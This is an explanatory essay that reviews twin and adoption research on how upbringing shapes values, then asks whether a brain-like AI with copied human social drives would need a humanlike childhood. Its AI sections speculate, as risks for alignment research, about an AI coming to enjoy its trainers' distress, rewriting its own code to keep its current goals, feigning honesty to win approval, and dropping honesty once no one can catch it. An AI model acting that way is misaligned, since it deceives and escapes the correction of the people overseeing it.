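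Cooperativeness, a personality scale that covers helpfulness, empathy and tolerance, is probably the behavioural measure closest to concern for others. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations of .59 for identical twins and .40 for fraternal twins. These imply that genes (A) account for 38% of the differences between people and shared environment (C) for 21%, which is a substantial effect of the home. But these twins were still young, and shared-environment effects often shrink once people leave home.

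Callousness is more heritable. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of British twins from age seven to 16. Genes explained 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting level, but 43.6% in how the traits changed over time. An earlier British study, summarized in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, used teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds. It estimated the heritability of high callousness at 67% and the contribution of shared environment (C) at 6%, with a confidence interval for C from −23% to 35%.

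Researchers have begun to study moral attitudes more directly. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* studied how strongly Norwegian twins react to injustice and traced their reactions to two heritable motives, one principled and one opportunistic. Someone may therefore be quick to notice unfairness for selfish reasons, as Victor of Aveyron perhaps was. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research by Timothy Bates suggesting that genes also influence whether people judge actions by their consequences or by moral rules.

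### Religion and politics

The shared home has much more influence on which group people belong to. *Heritability* cites a 1990 study by Lindon Eaves and colleagues that found a strong effect of the shared environment on religious affiliation. It also cites Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott (2012), who found the same for political party but not for how liberal or conservative people are. An American who grows up among Democrats will probably become a Democrat, but genes have more influence on how liberal or conservative a Democrat that person is.

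Byrnes calls this "setting defaults". A child adopts a political party from the surrounding culture and often never changes it, partly because both major American parties have room for people with very different temperaments. Upbringing can also make unusual options available. Hardly any Americans live in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to settle there than someone who has never heard of it. The same should apply to unusual values, since a child of vegans at least knows that people can live without meat.

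The childhood home influences how religious people are mainly while they are young. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked male twins in their early thirties how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. The shared home explained 56% of the differences in childhood religiousness but only 18% in adulthood, while the share explained by genes rose from 12% to 44%. The men may have misremembered their childhoods, though, and brothers who went to church together may have reported similar religiousness even if only one of them believed, which could exaggerate the home's influence in childhood.

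| Outcome | Age | Genes (A) | Shared home (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 18–33 | 28% | 0% |
| Universalism | 18–33 | 33% | 2% |
| Tradition | 18–33 | 38% | 15% |
| Cooperativeness | Childhood and adolescence | 38% | 21% |
| High callousness | 7 | 67% | 6% |
| Religiousness, as recalled | Childhood | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness | Early thirties | 44% | 18% |

Political attitudes seem to follow a similar course. In 2009 Hatemi and colleagues reported that genes had no measurable influence on them before early adulthood, while the influence of the shared home grew through adolescence. Genes had a sizeable influence on the attitudes of people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home.

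A newer German study, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, complicates this. It measured authoritarianism (roughly, a preference for obedience and convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). According to PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently*, the data came from 1,440 families, including twins, their parents and their other siblings. Parents passed on authoritarianism partly through the environment, but their environmental effect on social dominance orientation was negligible. Differences between people grew with age because of surroundings that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings, which might include a school class or a group of friends. The researchers had expected genetic differences to grow instead, especially for authoritarianism.

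Adoptive families provide a more direct test of whether parents' influence lasts. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 on average. They found that parents had influenced their children through both genes and the environment for most of the seven political attitudes they measured. The environmental influence was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. Egalitarianism is close to a value, so this is some of the best evidence that ordinary parents can have a lasting effect on what their children care about.

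### Judith Harris and the peer group

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, made the best-known argument against parental influence in a 1995 article and then in a book, *The Nurture Assumption* (1998). She started from the finding that adopted siblings raised together hardly resemble each other in personality as adults. If the way parents behave had a strong and consistent effect, growing up with the same parents should have made the siblings more alike. Studies that link kind parents with kind children usually don't account for genes, so Harris thought they couldn't show that parents had made any difference.

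She also argued that children learn separately how to behave in each setting. A boy who gets his way at home by crying soon discovers that this doesn't work at school. Adults spend most of their lives outside their parents' home, so they keep what they learned outside it. Harris thought they had learned it mainly from other children. Children identify with a group of others like themselves and adopt its norms, but also take on different roles within it, such as leader or clown. One of her examples was the sons of the British upper class, who saw little of their fathers but came home from boarding school with their fathers' accent and manners.

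Harris accepted that parents affect how their children behave at home and how they feel about their parents. She also accepted that parents could pass on things that other children take little interest in, such as religion. Her theory therefore fits the large effect of the shared home on religious affiliation.

But the same evidence also counts against Harris's explanation. Twins are the same age, often attend the same school and have many of the same friends. If those friends led them to adopt the same norms, twins should become more alike for non-genetic reasons, which would raise C. A C near zero is therefore evidence against a strong, uniform influence of peers as well as parents. In *No Two Alike* (2006), Harris put more weight on how children find their own place in a group. Identical twins might have the same friends but different status among them, which would contribute to E. This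 is possible, but it explains why twins differ, not why a group's members come to share values.

Recent research gives mixed support to the idea that peers matter more than parents. In the German study, surroundings shared only by twins had a growing influence on political attitudes, as we would expect if friends affected those attitudes. But *A person‐centered and genetically informed approach toward characterizing multidomain resilience* compared identical twins in poor neighbourhoods and found that the twin who had less conflict with their parents (r = −.20) and more involved parents (r = .25) tended to be more resilient. Their friends' popularity and drug-related behaviour made no detectable difference. However, resilience isn't a value, and Harris was more interested in the norms of a whole group than in the traits of individual friends.

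In 2000 Andrew Collins, Eleanor Maccoby and three colleagues published a reply to Harris and others who doubted parental influence. They pointed out that parents affect which peers a child meets, for example by choosing a neighbourhood or school, and that improving parenting in experiments can change children's behaviour. Both points are correct, but neither shows that differences among ordinary parents have a large effect on adults.

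### How the formulas can hide an effect of the home

The formulas assume that the effects of genes and the home add up. But suppose half of all children were born inclined to copy their parents and the other half to do the opposite. Copiers would become generous in generous homes and selfish in selfish ones, while rebels would do the reverse. Identical twins would always match, because they would have the same inclination and the same home. Fraternal twins would correlate at .50. The formulas would therefore give A = 1 and C = 0, although no child's generosity could be predicted without knowing whether the home was generous. Comparing adopted siblings wouldn't reveal the home's effect either, since a copier and a rebel in the same home would turn out differently.

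If the same inclination led to opposite results in opposite homes, identical twins raised apart would be less alike than those raised together. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that identical twins raised apart correlated at about .50 on personality scales, and those raised together at .49. Such strong interactions therefore can't be common in personality, although many of the separated twins grew up in fairly similar homes. *Heritability* also cites a 2020 adoption study that found the effects of biological and adoptive parents on education simply added together. Nobody has tested values as thoroughly. If secure children are readier to adopt their parents' standards, as attachment theory suggests, values would show a mild form of this kind of interaction.

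Genes can also act in combination, which makes the estimate of C too low. Fraternal twins share half of their variable genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes that affect a trait only when they occur together. Suppose that genes acting separately explain 20% of the variation in a trait, pairs of genes another 20%, and the home 10%. The correlation would be .20 + .20 + .10 = .50 for identical twins and .10 + .05 + .10 = .25 for fraternal twins. The formulas would then give C = 2 × .25 − .50 = 0, even though the home explains 10% of the variation.

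Something like this may have happened with benevolence in the Australian study. The correlations were .33 for identical twins and .01 for fraternal twins, so the formulas give A = .64 and C = −.31, but C can't be negative. The published estimate of zero for C came from a statistical model that doesn't allow negative values. With so few twins, this result could be chance, but Byrnes argues that combinations of genes matter a lot for personality and behaviour. He considers C small mainly because of adoption studies, which avoid this problem. Biologically unrelated adopted siblings share only their home, so their correlation directly estimates C.

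Adoption studies also have a drawback, because agencies screen the parents. In 1999 Michael Stoolmiller argued that these studies underestimate the effect of the home because adoptive families are so similar. If all the homes in a study are kind and comfortable, the study can't show what an unkind home does. In 2007 Matt McGue and colleagues found that adoptive parents varied less than other parents in social class, and much less in antisocial behaviour and drug problems. But allowing for this hardly changed how alike adopted siblings were in delinquency, drug use or IQ. Stoolmiller's objection therefore seems less serious for ordinary homes than he feared, though it still applies to neglectful homes, which hardly ever appear in these studies.

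Some errors make C look too large. People tend to marry others with similar politics and religion, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the genes that affect these attitudes. If they shared 60% and heritability were 40%, the estimate of C would be 8 percentage points too high. This could explain some of the apparent effect of the home on authoritarianism or religiousness, but not all of an effect as large as 56%.

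Twins may also influence each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied the earnings of American twins, including the part that depends on which firm a person works for. The heritability of that part fell substantially when they left out pairs who worked at the same firm. Identical twins who talk about politics every week could likewise keep their opinions similar, and the formulas would count this as a genetic effect. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that if parents pass on half of a cultural trait to each child, researchers can't tell this apart from genetic inheritance without data on separated families.

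### Parents who treat their children differently

Even if C is low, parents could also affect each child differently. If a father is patient with one daughter and harsh with the other, he makes them less alike, and his effect counts as E. Most of the differences in values fall under E, so such effects could be large.

*Heritability* cites a 2000 review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron of measured differences in how parents, siblings, teachers and friends treated children from the same family. None of these differences had an effect that could be clearly distinguished from zero. Where researchers do find a link between parenting and a child's problems, parents may be responding to problems the child already had, as *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* points out. Genes can also produce such links. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive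 personality in adulthood?* followed 1,094 pairs of twins from age 14 and found that genes explained much of the connection.

Studies of identical twins can rule out genes as the explanation for differences between them. Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025), in *Parenting in childhood predicts personality in early adulthood*, used a sample of 2,232 British twins. The twin whose mother had been more affectionate between the ages of five and ten tended to be more open, conscientious and agreeable at 18. The effects were quite small, as Wertz stressed in PsyPost's *Maternal warmth in childhood predicts key personality traits years later*. Some of the affection may also have been a response to a twin who was already easier to like. But the results are evidence that parents can influence agreeableness, a trait close to benevolence, in ways that estimates of shared environment (C) would miss.

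### Callousness and warm parenting

The evidence is better for callousness, at least in young children. *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* (Waller, Hyde and colleagues, 2018) found that when parents treated identical twins differently, the twin who received harsher or less warm parenting showed more callous-unemotional traits. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach with 550 twins averaging about 14 years old and found a weaker link with warmth.

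The *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes a twin study that examined parental harshness and warmth separately. Genes explained almost all of the link between harsh parenting and callousness, but only about half of the link between warmth and callousness. Callousness was also less heritable in warm, involved families. Warmth may therefore keep some genetically predisposed children from becoming callous.

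A 2016 study by Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 American children whom unrelated families had adopted, typically within days of birth. Children whose birth mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, although those mothers had not raised them. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers tidying up toys with them and counted how often each mother praised her child. Children who were praised more were later less callous, and among them the birth mother's history made no detectable difference.

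This study avoids the most obvious genetic explanation because the adoptive mothers who praised the children were not genetically related to them. Callous toddlers may also discourage praise, but the result held after the researchers controlled for the children's callousness at 18 months. However, the adoptive mothers also rated the children's callousness, and a mother who praises her child a lot may describe the child more kindly. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) reports a similar finding for fearlessness. Fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless children, who were more likely to become callous, but positive parenting weakened this path.

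These findings agree with the lower callousness of foster boys in the Bucharest trial, and they show that parenting can affect a highly heritable trait. Nobody has yet shown that praise at 18 months affects what a person values at 30. Twin studies suggest that such effects usually fade, though an effect confined to a small group of high-risk children could last without noticeably raising C.

### Why deprivation can do great harm when C is near zero

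A near-zero C is compatible with the evidence from orphanages, because C measures how much of the variation across a whole population comes from differences between homes, and a rare experience contributes very little to this, however harmful it is. If a proportion p of children have an experience that changes a trait by d standard deviations, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. If one child in 1,000 is severely deprived and loses two standard deviations of concern for others, the contribution is .001 × .999 × 4, or about 0.4% of the variance. But a deprived child who would have been average ends up with less concern for others than about 98% of other children.

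| Experience | Children affected | Effect (standard deviations) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe deprivation | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.4% |
| A slightly warmer home | 1 in 2 | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| Something every home provides | All | Any size | 0% |

In this example, severe deprivation and a slightly warmer home would contribute equally to C, although the deprivation would be disastrous for a child and the extra warmth barely noticeable. A twin study couldn't reliably detect either effect. In practice, it would probably include no severely deprived children, because researchers recruit twins from families willing to answer questionnaires.

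The last row matters most for whether values depend on upbringing. Care that every child in a study receives can't explain differences between the children, even if nobody could develop concern for others without it. The same is true of hearing speech. The effects of genes that everyone shares can be just as hard to detect. *Heritability* gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes build arms, but most people with fewer than two have lost one in an accident, so the number of arms has low heritability.

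For this reason, Byrnes applies the rule that parents have little effect only to common, middle-class ways of raising children. He excludes extreme neglect, severe poverty and anything too new or unusual to appear in the studies. The same limits apply to Scarr's claim about ordinary homes.

Twin studies also miss most of the influence of the wider society, because the families they compare usually live in the same country at the same time. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, noted that studies within countries had found virtually no effect of the shared environment on happiness but had ignored differences in average happiness between countries. They therefore simulated twins from around the world to include those differences. The same problem must affect studies of values, since a child adopted from Seoul into a Swedish family also grows up with Swedish schools,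 laws and neighbours.

Changes over time show how large such influences can be. In the early 1970s about one American in ten told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that sex between two adults of the same sex was not wrong at all. By the late 2010s more than half did. Americans' genes can't have changed that much in under 50 years, but twin studies at the start and end of that period could have found the same heritability.

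## Would an AI with copied human drives need a humanlike childhood?

Everyone in a twin or adoption study has human drives and a human upbringing. An AI would start with neither, so its designers would have to decide how much of each to supply.

Steve Byrnes's answer concerns what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which nobody has built yet. He expects it to learn throughout its life with algorithms similar to the human brain's, whereas today's chatbots start by learning to predict human text. Brain-like AGI would have a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens as good or bad, and it would learn to seek whatever scores well. In people, innate drives do the same job by making food pleasant when they are hungry and making injuries hurt.

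Byrnes proposes, roughly, that the right innate social drives plus the right life experience should produce an AGI with kind and helpful values. Designers would work out which drives lead people to be kind and write similar ones into the reward function, leaving out drives such as rage and lust for power. They would rely on their knowledge of how such drives develop into values. Byrnes is more hopeful about this approach than about specifying an AI's goals directly, but he expects even his favourite version of it to fail.

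### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes the two drives he thinks matter most. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend feels good while thinking about you. For example, Sympathy Reward may make a woman happy for her brother when he finds a job. If he then thanks her for helping with his application, Approval Reward adds to her pleasure.

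In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that a single brain circuit produces both drives. The circuit responds to how another person seems to feel, and responds most strongly at certain moments, such as when that person makes eye contact. People who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at, so a circuit that rewards us when other people are pleased will often reward us when they are pleased with us. As a result, we learn to want to be liked.

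The circuit also has a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. With an enemy it works in reverse, making us enjoy the person's suffering and want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave the enemy setting out of an AI.

He thinks an AI needs both friendly drives. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently drugged, because drugged people feel pleasure. In humans, Approval Reward works against such outcomes by leading people to take pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want.

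Most of this is conjecture. Byrnes has not identified the brain cells that would make up the circuit, and he is much less confident about these drives than about his general account of how the brain learns.

### The argument for a humanlike childhood

If Byrnes is right about the drives, someone could argue that the AI also needs a human upbringing:

1. An AI with copies of human social drives would respond to its upbringing much as a child does.
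2. Those drives lead to concern for others only in someone who grows up with people who respond to them.
3. No other kind of experience could do the same job.
4. The effects of childhood would last after the AI began to act in the world.

The first three premises imply that the AI would need something like a human childhood to acquire humanlike values, and the fourth implies that such a childhood would be worth the effort of providing.

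### The response to kindness is built in

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, attacked a cruder version of this argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a television story in which a spaceship captain finds a lever that makes an enemy ship dematerialize, pulls it off and takes it back to his own ship, where it works just as well. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family are making the same mistake, because kind parenting depends on machinery inside the child.

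The machinery is easy to overlook because every child has it, while parents differ. Twin studies miss it for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also argues that a trait that appears only in certain environments takes more genetic machinery than the same trait appearing in all of them. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs all the machinery for growing the coat, plus a way to sense cold and trigger hair growth in response. By the same reasoning, programmers would find it easier to make an AI that is always nice than one that becomes nice only if it has kind parents.

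This reasoning works less well for animals that learn. A rat can learn to press a bar only when a light is on, although it has no genes for bars or lights. An AI that learned from rewards could also pick up many conditional responses that nobody had programmed. But it would learn only what its reward function favoured. If nothing in that function depended on other people's feelings, loving parents could teach the AI how to please them when it wanted something, but not to care about them.

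Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that a humanlike childhood wouldn't give human values to an AI without social drives. The case of Gua the chimpanzee supports this. Byrnes also accepts it, which is why he proposes copying the drives.

But the copies might also include responses to bad treatment. Yudkowsky notes that people seem to have an innate tendency to return hatred for hatred as well as kindness for kindness, and he doubts that any programmer would deliberately write the code for a sullen teenager. Someone who copied human circuits without fully understanding them could include that tendency by accident, though. In Byrnes's sketch, whether we see people as friends or enemies depends partly on whether good or bad things happen to us around them. An AI whose trainers constantly frustrated it might come to see them as enemies, and would then find their distress rewarding.

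Byrnes's simplest remedy is to fix the setting permanently at "friend". But an AI that could never feel spite might fail to notice it in someone else, because in his theory people recognise feelings in others partly by having similar feelings themselves. He therefore considers allowing a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

Designers would also have to look for responses they didn't know about. If Belsky is right that harsh care is a cue, the circuits they copy may include some that respond to it. For an AI with those circuits, a bad childhood could be worse than none. A faithful copy of the human drives would plausibly include them, but Byrnes doesn't want a faithful copy.

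### What the drives need

Evidence from orphanages, communal nurseries and kibbutzim supports a weak version of the second premise, which is that children need someone responsive but not necessarily a mother.

Findings about neglected children may not apply to an AI, which may not depend on adults for food, warmth and relief from fear as babies do. If neglected children sometimes become less concerned about others because they are so often frightened, an AI that can't be frightened wouldn't need comforting. If the cause is too little practice at reading people, an AI might get that practice in another way. We can't tell from studies of deprived children which explanation is right, because neglect removes both the comfort and the practice.

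Byrnes's theory implies, more specifically, that the drives need situations that activate them. An AI could experience Sympathy Reward just by watching people who show their feelings, but it could learn to value approval only from people who react to it. Byrnes thinks a loving human family would probably provide both, though he doubts that an AI needs one. The third premise is therefore unproven, and research on children can't establish it, because nobody has raised a child using a substitute for people.

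How much company matters also depends on how an AI would come to hold a particular value. Byrnes distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. Pride can begin with other people, as when a boy becomes proud of his honesty because older cousins he admires despise liars. It can also begin with a person's own likes or dislikes. Someone who hates being confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being truthful and clear.

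Byrnes prefers the second way for an AI. An AI that depends on a person's approval will notice what earns it, and seeming honest earns approval as reliably as being honest and is probably easier to learn. If an AI's honesty could instead come from an innate dislike of confusion, its designers would depend less on its social environment and more on getting that drive right.

### Whether childhood would wash out

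On the fourth premise, Byrnes starts from the view that designers should mostly forget about the AI's childhood. Brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so it would eventually settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting suited its drives and the real world. He compares it to a child who behaves as the parents wish while living at home, then moves to a distant city and finds that other habits and beliefs fit better.

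This follows from his view that the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward. Suppose an AI learned to be polite because its first trainers smiled whenever it said thank you. If nobody later reacted to its politeness, it would gradually stop being polite. Its concern for people's happiness should last longer, because Sympathy Reward would keep reinforcing it wherever there were people.

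Studies of adults partly support this view, since the childhood home's influence on religiousness faded in adulthood and kibbutz members' attitudes to property changed. But these studies measured what people valued, and the people in them had received adequate care as children. They don't show that later experience makes up for the lack of a required input, and the Romanian adoptees' disinhibition suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

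Byrnes accepts that his starting point is too simple, and he mentions four exceptions:

- People who grow up in very different cultures or religions tend to keep different ideas of a good life.
- Feral children and children from Romanian orphanages show that extreme childhoods can have lasting effects.
- Childhood might wash out given unlimited time, but an AGI may soon do things that it can't undo. It could also rewrite its own code to preserve what it wanted at that moment.
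- An AGI's childhood could be far stranger than any human one.

The third exception is the most important for an AI. A man who leaves home with foolish ideas about money can lose his savings at 22 and be sensible by 40. But an AI that left training with a foolish idea about what people want could act on it across the world before experience corrected it. Even if the effects of its childhood would have faded within a year, what it did in the first month could matter more than everything it did afterwards.

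An AI also need not have sensitive periods, because its designers could choose whether any part of it ever stopped learning. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a problem with either choice. Suppose designers label many examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and the AI learns to react to them as good and bad. If it never stops learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning from the labels, its understanding of the world will still change, and its old reactions may no longer apply to the right things.

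Byrnes finds both options worrying but leans towards continued learning, which he thinks is how people already live. If designers followed him, the AI's childhood would matter less and its later surroundings more.

Those later surroundings could be a problem, because adult humans live among people of roughly equal power who can catch and shame a liar, and an AI might not. Byrnes presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. An AI far cleverer than everyone around it would know that nobody could catch it, so it would lose this restraint. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom can expose them, and that Byrnes hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right, so he seems to care about being honest and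 not just about his reputation.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power but wouldn't develop automatically. If the pessimist is right, even the best childhood would not be enough, because the AI would soon leave the conditions that keep people honest.

### Two ways to argue that the AI would be safe

Suppose an AI's designers have copied the drives and chosen an upbringing. Byrnes describes two arguments they could give for trusting the result.

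The easier argument is that the AI falls within the human range in every respect. Whatever is true of people would then be true of the AI, even if nobody understood how drives and experience combine. Parents rely on similar reasoning, since they can't explain how a baby acquires a conscience but know that babies raised in homes like theirs usually develop one.

For the harder argument to work, designers would have to know which features of the drives and of experience have which effects, and use this knowledge to design an AI with the character they want. Byrnes says the necessary textbook has yet to be written.

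Byrnes thinks only the harder argument will be available, because an AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to copy the drives completely. The designers would also have removed some drives on purpose. The AI might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain could hold, and Byrnes doesn't know what that would do to its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness among people, and would hesitate to rely on one so far outside the human range.

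Giving an AI a humanlike childhood would remove only one of the differences between it and a person. An AI with incomplete drives might respond to a loving family in ways that no child ever has. Copying a whole childhood is still appealing, partly because it seems the cautious choice if nobody knows which parts are essential.

Byrnes's condition that the AI be humanlike in every respect may be too strict. Children born blind grow up to care about other people, so sight evidently isn't essential, and lacking it wouldn't by itself make an AI suspect. But we know this only because many blind children have grown up, and nobody has comparable experience of minds without bodies or with only some human drives. Being humanlike also doesn't guarantee good values, since some humans are torturers.

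### How the AI would know whom to care about

Faces, voices and touch show how much a copied drive could depend on having a body. Like imprinting, Sympathy Reward needs a way to find its target, which in this case is people and not furniture. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests how the brain solves this problem:

1. Simple innate detectors respond to faces, human ways of walking, voices and gentle touch. Any of them can switch on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of another person".
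2. A learned predictor picks up what usually accompanies this signal. Eventually a name or a memory can switch it on when nobody is there.
3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling it represents at that moment is therefore likely to be one it attributes to the other person.
4. A second predictor, which has learned from the person's own feelings, registers whether this feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.
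5. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure produces a reward and their displeasure a penalty. Both are larger if the person seems important.

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes illustrates the general idea with the example of a punch in the stomach. The thought of someone else being punched overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, so it produces a faint cringe.

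Suppose designers copy this circuit into an AI that schedules operations at a hospital and knows the patients only from written records. One patient is in severe pain, and the hospital has postponed his operation three times. A human clerk who read his file might feel sorry for him, because she has seen people in pain and the file brings them to mind. The AI has no camera or microphone, so its detectors have never responded to anything and its predictors have had nothing to learn from. His pain would therefore produce no penalty, even though the AI has an exact copy of the human drive.

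The designers could let the AI watch videos of people before it started work. Software can already recognise faces and speech, so the first step would be fairly easy. The AI might then learn to connect written names with the people in the videos. But its sympathy could extend too far, to cartoon characters or talking toys. People make such mistakes too. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's LaMDA chatbot because he believed it was sentient.

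The AI would also have to keep caring about patients it couldn't see. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a frightened man could close his eyes, feel better and learn that unseen spiders are harmless. So the thought of a nearby spider has to be unpleasant in itself. Similarly, if the scheduling AI received a penalty only when it saw a face in pain, it would learn that patients it couldn't see don't matter.

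But if the thought alone is unpleasant, the AI has a reason to avoid it. People often deal with others' suffering by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is unimportant or not so badly off. Byrnes thinks that wanting to be a compassionate person, which comes from Approval Reward, helps stop people from always doing this. The scheduling AI might need Approval Reward for the same reason.

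The third and fourth steps are harder to copy. People can read others' feelings from their own because other people have similar bodies and brains. The AI has no human body, so it can't know from experience how a punch in the stomach feels. Its designers could try to give it humanlike emotions, or they could let it form its own concepts of human emotions by observation, then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards the second method but hasn't settled on it. An AI built that way would need to have observed a great deal of human pain, but it would not need to have felt pain itself in childhood.

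What the AI observed would affect whom it cared about. If the videos mostly showed healthy adults talking, it might respond less to a patient with a disfigured face or someone who uses sign language. How far people's sympathy extends also depends partly on culture. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after friends do. Byrnes would build the AI to sympathise only with people, and would rely on human concern to protect animals.

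Byrnes thinks the circuit behind Approval Reward can make some people mainly compassionate and others mainly eager for admiration, depending on when it is most active. If it usually responds while others are thinking about us, we mainly learn to want to be liked. A child also sees people who are thinking about something else, because adults spend much of the day dealing with each other. An AI that met people only through their typed requests would nearly always meet them while they were thinking about it. If Byrnes is right, it could have the same drives as a compassionate person and still end up caring more about what people thought of it than about how they were doing.

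## Proposals for raising an AI

The idea of raising a machine is about as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about 60 programmers might need 50 years to write one that simulated an adult, so he suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped this would be easier because he compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

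Turing expected educating the machine to take about as much work as educating a human child. He thought it would need private lessons, because other children would make fun of it at school. He didn't think it would need legs or eyes, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned a great deal once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. He also wanted an "unemotional" channel, such as a language, because rewards and punishments carry very little information. A boy who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before he learned it.

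Turing's plan was designed to make a machine intelligent and did not aim to make it kind. Later proposals keep his division between the program and its education but put much more into the program.

### Social drives first, then a family

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly proposed giving a brain-like AI basic social drives and then raising it among people. The drives would have to work before the AI had any concepts or language, as an infant's attraction to faces does. They thought such drives might be essential for intelligence as well as friendliness, presumably because a system that seeks people out can learn more from them. The claim about intelligence is weaker now that language models have learned to hold conversations and solve problems without any drive to seek company.

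In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk recommends rearing an AI much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment. He prefers this to a formula because he doubts that anyone could write one that captures human interests.

One of his three co-authors no longer thinks the 2017 approach is adequate, even for a fairly humanlike AI. He argues in an online comment that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the AI probably wouldn't have them. He also argues that people behave well largely because of the society around them, and that an AI wouldn't be in the same position.

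He uses slavery and genocide as examples. Some instigators are psychopaths, but many participants have normal social instincts. They persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't human, or they go along because their families would suffer if they objected. Another commenter replied that a language model has no peer group to put pressure on it. But an AI that worked alongside thousands of copies of itself might have one.

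The second reason is that most people who took part in atrocities had been brought up by families. This is the more serious objection to relying on upbringing, because it would apply even if neuroscientists copied human drives perfectly.

### A childhood that takes a week

Byrnes thinks raising an AI in a loving human family would probably work if the AI had the right drives, but he doubts it would be practical. Electronic switches are about ten million times as fast as nerve cells. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, an AI could still think 1,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it could get through 20 years of experience in just over a week.

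People can't speed up to match. Suppose the designers want 5,000 of those hours to be live contact with a human, which is only about 40 minutes a day over 20 years:

- The other 170,000 hours of experience take 170 hours.
- The 5,000 hours of live contact still take 5,000 hours.
- The whole childhood therefore takes about 5,170 hours, or seven months without a break, and live contact accounts for 97% of it.

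The designers would probably need many attempts, and Byrnes worries that teams that didn't raise their AI in a family would finish first. One way to save time is to let ten copies of the AI talk to ten people at once and then merge what they have learned, which would cut the 5,000 hours to 500. Byrnes thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much, especially if the conversations covered different topics. But a relationship is harder to divide among ten people than lessons are. The children in Tizard's London nurseries had plenty of adults to talk to, and their problems seem to have come from having so many adults in their lives.

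The calculation also depends on the AI being fast. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brain-like AI, thinks large speed-ups are unlikely on current types of chip. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he estimates that 1,000 high-end chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or somewhat faster if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. At human speed, childhood would already take 20 years, so live contact would not make it longer.

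Turing assumed the parts of his machine would be about 1,000 times as fast as nerve cells, but he treated the extra speed as a margin for inefficiency, not as a way to shorten the machine's childhood.

### Learning by watching

Byrnes suggests that an AI could do most of its social learning by watching videos, which can run at any speed. People could also label which characters in the videos deserve admiration, since in his theory we tend to imitate people we admire and adopt their values. Parents can't choose whom their child admires, and the child may well prefer the class bully to them, but an AI's designers might be able to make that choice.

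He bases this partly on the work of the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that deliberate teaching is rare in most societies and that children learn mainly by watching. A 2009 study by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff also supports this. In the study, an adult taught one child to make a toy while a sibling waited nearby. Mayan children from traditional families in Guatemala paid more attention to their sibling's lesson than European American children did, and later needed less help to make the toy themselves.

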